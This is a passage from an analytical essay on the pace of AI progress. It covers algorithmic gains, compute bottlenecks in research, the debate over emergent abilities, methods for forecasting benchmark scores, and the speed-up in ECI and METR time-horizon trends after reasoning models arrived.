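These gains also grew with the size of the problem. For finding the closest match to an item in a data set, better algorithms gave a 15-fold improvement with 100 items and about a 4-million-fold improvement with 100 million. Across all the algorithm families, 18% improved faster than hardware on problems of size one thousand, but 43% did on problems of size one billion. Like these algorithms, the transformer becomes more valuable as people use it on larger problems.

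The comparison shows that individual algorithms tend to improve in jumps, but it is weaker evidence about language models as a whole. This is because Sherry and Thompson studied problems with exact solutions, while a language model combines many methods with large amounts of data. Redwood Research observed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been somewhat bumpy but METR's time horizon had risen surprisingly smoothly, probably because different improvements average out.

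### Why discoveries need compute

Compute may also help researchers make discoveries. Hanson proposed this in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, to explain why hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers can explore most of them only once computers are fast enough.

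Language models strengthen this idea because small experiments can be misleading. In a small model, a scale-dependent method may look unremarkable or even worse than the existing method. By contrast, many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. Forethought adds that larger experiments make good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that someone would soon notice.

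Economists describe the link with a production function, which relates the output of research to its inputs. In the version from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the improvement in algorithms over a short period is

change in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the quality of current algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour. The function F combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort. The exponent φ reflects whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. θ and γ are constants.

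The most important number is σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is one half, and a company then increases its number of researchers a hundredfold without buying more chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold, because the extra researchers can design better experiments. If σ is one half, effort less than doubles, however many people the company hires, because they are waiting for chips. Multiplying both inputs by 100 raises effort a hundredfold in either case.

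Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. But realistic experiments require more compute as models grow, so they also tried replacing compute in the estimate with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. This gave −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

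The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to decide between them. The data cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate fits better with the evidence on scale-dependent algorithms, since researchers would need large experiments to recognise them, but it relies more heavily on the assumption about research compute. More recent work hasn't settled the question, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

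Forethought suggested in its 2025 report that more efficient algorithms might relieve a shortage of compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help because companies would use the same efficiency gains to train larger models, and realistic experiments would grow with them.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, thinks that ideas have again become the main limit on progress and that the field has more companies than ideas. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tried many things to see what worked. He called the period from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could rely on more data and compute to improve results. He argued that training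 text is finite and that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything.

Sutskever's evidence is that past breakthroughs needed little compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he compared to about two today. A company trying something new therefore doesn't need the largest computers to show that it works.

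In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel replied that people had not recognised the transformer's importance straight away, and that it became the standard design only after proving itself with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute for research, because its larger rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers and on many separate projects.

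Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen Patel's reply. In their smallest experiments, at around 10^15 operations, the transformer was only about six times as efficient as the LSTM. A single comparison of that size could not have shown that the lead would grow to several hundredfold with more compute. Sutskever is probably right that inventing a method can take little compute, but finding out which inventions matter takes a lot. This makes a long period without discoveries less likely while compute keeps growing, since each increase lets researchers test ideas they could not properly test before.

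In the interview that The Decoder (2025) reported on, Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do. Two days after the report, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Studies of past algorithmic progress cannot test whether fixing the poor generalisation needs a new idea, because they measure only ideas already found.

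## Language-model abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even if compute and algorithms improve steadily, a particular ability could arrive suddenly. Scaling laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to add two numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

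One example is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right. The score then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. The scores of Google's LaMDA models also stayed near zero while training compute rose several thousandfold, then jumped at about 10^23 operations.

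These are jumps across model size, and they become jumps in time only when somebody releases a larger model. OpenAI described all the sizes of GPT-3 together in 2020, so the jump in arithmetic was between models that came out at the same time. There was a jump in time on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, and OpenAI suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. In 2022 Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

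The jump on Word in Context came between two versions of PaLM, the larger of which used nearly nine times as much compute as the smaller. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals about 16 months of growth. Models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

The scale at which an ability appears can also differ between model families. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

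### The scoring argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer takes ten steps, that all ten must be right, and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance that all ten steps are right = p^10

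| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The first model scores 50% on a test that gives credit for each step, but almost zero on an all-or-nothing test. If the all-or-nothing test has only 100 questions, the model has a 90% chance of getting none right, which would make it seem to lack an ability it partly has.

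Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it matched exactly, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact matching but used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at the abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and one that gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first.

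Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed flat. But on three tasks, the jump appeared on every metric BIG-Bench offered, including some that give partial credit.

### What the reply leaves standing

For many tasks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a new model raises accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from about 35% to about 90%, which is a large and real gain for its users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of score depends on what it means to master the task as well as on the score's mathematical form.

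Strict scoring alone doesn't make abilities appear suddenly, however. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Success on the ten-step task then rises from 11% to 35%, 60%, 78% and 88% over four years. Success on a hundred-step task follows nearly the same curve about three years later, so longer tasks become possible later but not more abruptly. For the success rate to leap within a few months, the error rate would have to fall unusually fast, or companies would have to go a long time between releases.

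Some abilities still appear abruptly under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the models gave to the options. All three measures began to improve only once a model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a different kind of threshold, in which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task. Changing the score cannot remove that limit, but today's much deeper models aren't necessarily close to similar limits.

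A curve that looks smooth afterwards may still have been hard to predict. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring argument had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues could see loss improving before the scores did, but they could not predict from this the model size at which the scores would rise. They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from those subjects.

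*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) identifies an additional difficulty with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to particular wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model assigns the right option a probability of 40%, it succeeds when the three others get 20% each but fails when one of them gets 45%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

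### Training the same model many times

Most studies train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add long numbers, with 200 runs at each size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines, among other things, the model's starting parameters. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

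At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained a single model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on chance. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one, so scoring alone cannot explain them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

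Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, randomised parts of the final layers, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the split mostly separates models that had learned to answer in the required format from those that hadn't. It is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

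Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using ten runs of each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated series of numbers appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all twenty runs of the two largest sizes succeeded.

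The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which control how much each token draws on each earlier one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. This suggests that something inside the model changed suddenly along with its score.

Abilities that appear abruptly at scattered times can still add up to smooth overall progress, as small innovations do in other technologies. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, loss on general training text did not form separate groups, although loss on MMLU did.

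Researchers can sometimes forecast a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports forecasts of when 30 small transformers, trained with identical settings but different seeds, would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Induction relies on a simpler component that attends to the previous token, and the forecasts were based on when that component formed. They put the runs in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. The method works because researchers already knew which component comes before induction, but they have no such knowledge for most of the abilities that matter commercially or for safety.

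### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Companies would most like to know a large model's test scores before paying to train it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Scores on a test of common-sense questions were irregular in one set of experiments but predictable in another that used somewhat different models and question formats. The 39% is a strict count, however, because Lourie and colleagues classed S-shaped curves as irregular, since they are hard to extrapolate.

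Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results with a formula that allows for an S-shape:

−log(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, accuracy rises from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 runs and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

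A more flexible method also makes predictions more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extrapolate scores and reported an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard S-curves.

But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because the results were too noisy. Their method therefore cannot forecast an ability that the small models barely show, which is the case Wei and colleagues were worried about.

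van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed this case by making the test easier. They showed models part of a worked solution, or combined a model's token predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the whole solution. Even weak models then got some answers right, and scores rose smoothly as the hints got stronger. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the fitted curve is

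score = σ(a × log C + b × H + c)

where H is the strength of the hint, σ is an S-shaped curve, and a, b and c are constants. More help has much the same effect as more compute, so hinted results from small models show where they are on the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

They tried this on Delphi, a family of models trained with a single recipe. According to Marin's model page *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the project had already predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than training it took. Its GSM8K score was harder to predict, since models trained with less than 10^22 operations got at most about 2% of the problems right. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the 10^23-operation model's score to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve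 fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

Chance also affected the Delphi forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several random seeds at most model sizes, but 10.2 points when they used only one seed per size.

Forecasters can now sometimes predict a score on a known test from models a thousand times smaller, even when those models almost always fail. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes more than four years. But the Delphi forecast depends on the training recipe staying the same, and no leading company would keep its recipe for that long. Better data or methods could make the ability appear sooner, as they may have done for PaLM. Hints also require worked solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems.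 None of these methods can forecast an ability that no one has thought to test for.

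## Reasoning models and the faster trend after 2024

The way language models are trained changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The ECI and METR's time horizon have both grown about twice as fast since then. The speed-up is well established for mathematics and programming, but less so for work that a computer can't easily check.

### What changed in September 2024

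Older models could work through a problem step by step if a user asked them to, but developers had not trained them much for it. Reasoning models get this training through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write or grade solutions, so a company can keep training while it has suitable problems and enough chips. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare a number with the right answer or run code to see whether it works.

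Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. They may first write thousands of tokens, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. This should help most with long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents often have more trouble carrying out a long series of actions than with the individual steps. On the ten-step task described earlier, a model with 90% accuracy per step would raise its success rate from 35% to 60% by catching and fixing half of its mistakes.

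Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) treats "reasoning" as a loose label, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer computation and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. This makes it easier to show that progress sped up than to identify which change was responsible.

### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built another from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the last from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is capability, t is time and the other letters are constants:

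| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A possible jump and a new speed |
| Line with a break | Two lines that meet, or one if the data show no break | A new speed without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount every year |
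| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Speed rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A curve with more constants can usually fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions instead. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on models from the following six months. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated this until it ran out of data. It also checked whether leaving out a single model or a short stretch of the data changed which curve did best.

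Frequent releases can make progress look faster even when the underlying speed is the same, so Epoch AI ran the test on four versions of the data. One included every model that set a record, another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two tracked the best available score day by day. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress on three of the measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for the shape of the acceleration. Two straight lines imply that progress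 will continue at its new speed, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it will keep getting faster.

The reasoning split also had a small advantage over the other curves. Epoch AI tested the split's predictions on models left out of the fit, but when researchers added the split to the list of curves, they already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had no reason to include it.

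WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single trend line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the faster trend is partly a result of what companies chose to train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

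### A jump of about nine months

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record when they came out, and another to the 10 models that had set a record among non-reasoning models. The reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

Epoch AI also published the height of each line week by week, from which one can calculate the jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the two o1 models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The lower line rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding, so

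years of progress = (137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.73

The jump was therefore worth about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The change of slope soon mattered more. Extending the lower line shows how far ahead of the old trend the reasoning models have moved:

| Date | Reasoning line | Old trend, extended | Gap | Gap in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
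| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 17 April 2025 | 145.7 | 136.4 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| 11 September 2025 | 151.4 | 139.0 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| 28 May 2026 | 161.5 | 143.5 | 18.0 | 2.8 |

By April 2025, seven months after the jump, the faster slope had added as much as the jump had. By May 2026, the jump accounted for only about a quarter of the gap.

The nine-month jump depends on how one draws the lines. The better of the two new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, slightly below the line that later reasoning models define. Using its actual score shrinks the jump to between seven and eight months. The old trend is a bigger source of uncertainty, because Epoch AI's lower line includes models released as late as February 2025. On today's scores, the record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or only 3 points a year. Extending that trend to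 September 2024 puts o1-mini about two years ahead of it.

At first, reasoning models' scores were consistent with the old trend. The score of o1-mini falls within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting non-reasoning model in mid-September 2024, which runs from 127.4 to 137.8. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the range's upper limit, which was then about 139. It therefore took about three months to distinguish the new trend from a good result on the old one, and only later models could show that the slope had also changed.

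### METR's time horizons

METR's measure is independent of the ECI and shows a similar change. The curve that METR fits to each model's results has the same form as the ECI's:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points for this. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old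 margins of error.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The update covers only public models. A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers Anthropic's internal data.

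| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.9 times as fast as one that doubles every seven, and the new ECI trend is 2.2 times as steep as the old one. The two measures also roughly agree on the doubling times. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as they did when the index launched, the old ECI trend implies a doubling about every nine months and the new one about every four.

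Growth looks much less regular from one model to the next. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August. That pace would double the horizon every six and a half months, so a reader in August 2025 could reasonably have thought that the trend had never changed. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, without any very large jumps. Yet the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, which implies a doubling in less than two months.

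### How far to trust the long horizons

The longest horizons are the least certain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so the best models soon completed nearly all of them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. She explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long these would take people instead of timing them. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate the human times for these too.

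In January 2026, before she had seen the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. The older trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, was near the top of her range and about twice what the older trend implied.

Errors in the human times affect the length of the horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose times METR had guessed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If two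 models have horizons of 2 and 8 hours, multiplying both by 2.3 gives 4.6 and 18.4 hours, which are still two doublings apart.

An error that grew with task length would change the trend. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical expert would need. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and horizons would have grown faster. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

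### Tasks without an automatic check

The ECI and the time horizon both lean towards tasks that a program can score, which are also best suited to reinforcement learning. The faster trend might therefore apply only to this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require more judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

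Models have also improved at judgment. METR rated designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated the best designs as "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades are not enough to determine whether the rate of progress changed in 2024, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Companies have also begun to measure how models do on their employees' real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons predicted from ECI scores, using the stricter standard of 80% success. For the same models, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The ECI trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's real work is about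 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Models can be less capable at real work and still improve at it just as fast. Joel Becker of METR argues in *Straight lines on graphs* that capabilities differ greatly in level but tend to improve at similar rates. He cites a study by two colleagues that found strikingly similar growth in horizons across different kinds of task, even where models were much weaker, such as operating a computer by sight. He starts from the assumption that writing quality and research judgment also double every three to seven months, although he does not believe this is literally true.

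Naam's finding about growth challenges Becker's view more seriously, but it covers only four months at one company. The 80% standard is also hard to apply to real work because some requests may be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible at every task length, no model could meet the standard. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. His comparison is good evidence that the headline horizons don't describe everyday work, but weaker evidence that progress on everyday work hasn't accelerated.

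### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

Becker also doubts that reinforcement learning explains most of the break in METR's trend. He offers three other explanations:

- The tasks that METR can measure have become more like the tasks that companies train on, because both need cheap automatic scoring. The measured gains are real but cover a shrinking share of all tasks.
- METR's harder tasks may favour AI systems. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a model can check its score as often as it likes while it works.
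- The break could be luck, since the series had only about 20 effective data points.

Luck has become a weaker explanation as more models have come out, which Becker expected. Thirteen successive ECI records over 21 months have followed the steeper line fairly closely. The first explanation has held up better. WeirdML and the judgment tasks both suggest that gains were smaller where companies had trained less, although neither cleanly compares the pace before and after 2024. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning could still have played a large role by speeding up progress on the tasks it targeted, while METR's suite made the effect look more general than it was. Becker accepts that the pace probably did change for the kind of task METR measures. He suggests that, if so, pre-training improves models at almost everything, and post-training adds further gains in the fields that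 companies select.

The timing seems at first to count against reasoning models as the cause of the faster trend. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before o1. Ho, Denain and colleagues also dated the break to April 2024. Growth in METR's series became 40% faster in October.

If the method cannot represent a jump, one would expect it to place the break early. If capability jumped and sped up in September 2024, and an analyst fitted two lines that had to meet, the fit could reach the higher level only by starting the steeper line sooner. Epoch AI's two ECI lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. Such a fit could therefore place the break months before anything had changed.

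But the scores of individual models suggest that some of the acceleration began earlier. The best non-reasoning model scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024 and 137.6 a year later, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a gain of 11 points after almost no gain the year before. Even without reasoning models, the ECI frontier would have risen faster in 2024 than in 2023. The scores from this period are uncertain by several points, and some of the gain may have been a recovery from the flat stretch after GPT-4. Still, a single line of 6 points a year hides this faster rise and probably overstates how much of the acceleration came from reasoning.

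### How quickly one could have noticed

In Ho, Denain and colleagues' simulations, noise had the largest effect on how quickly their method detected an acceleration. When they raised it from half to four times the normal level, detection took about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster if all models sped up than if only a quarter did, but the size of the acceleration made little difference. The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

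When they applied their method to the real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast. They had set the threshold for an acceleration at twofold, so more than a year after o1, the largest change of speed in the recent record still fell just short. A lower threshold would have detected it but also raised more false alarms. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

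### A predicted plateau

A faster trend could also be the last stage before a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability that reasoning adds (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own S-curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off.

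Because the abilities multiply, one can take over as the other runs out. In this invented example, base ability doubles every year until year 3, and reasoning then doubles it twice more:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiplier from reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 32 |

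The bottom row alone shows five years of perfect exponential growth, which would lead a reader to expect 64 in year 6. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for the product of any number of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows roughly exponentially, but its growth slows as each component levels off and stops after the last one does. On this view, an exponential trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

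They fitted the model to the 15 record-setting systems in METR's data, the latest from November 2025. Base ability passed the midpoint of its S-curve in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, and its midpoint was in June 2025.

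Both curves fitted the existing data more closely than METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence. Unlike Epoch AI, Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same data they used to choose the curves, and their two-part model has more constants than an exponential. They also measured errors in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominated the result. METR instead fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

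Later data contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at its midpoint, which here is June 2025. The record horizon that month was between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling should have been three to four hours. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve.

The two-part model held up for longer. If METR's seven-month trend had continued from GPT-5, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by July 2026. Reasoning would then have been near its midpoint and could at most have doubled the horizon again, so if base ability had nearly levelled off, the ceiling would have been around 14 hours. A horizon of a working week is well above that, even given the uncertainty in long horizons.

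The plateau did not arrive on schedule, but the idea behind it could still be right. Ge and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no further breakthroughs, and a defender could say that one occurred in 2026. That would make the theory hard to refute unless its supporters say beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, makes a more testable prediction. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. The 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against a slowdown before November 2026, but it is not decisive, because a rate fitted over many months responds slowly to a recent change.

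## Faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025

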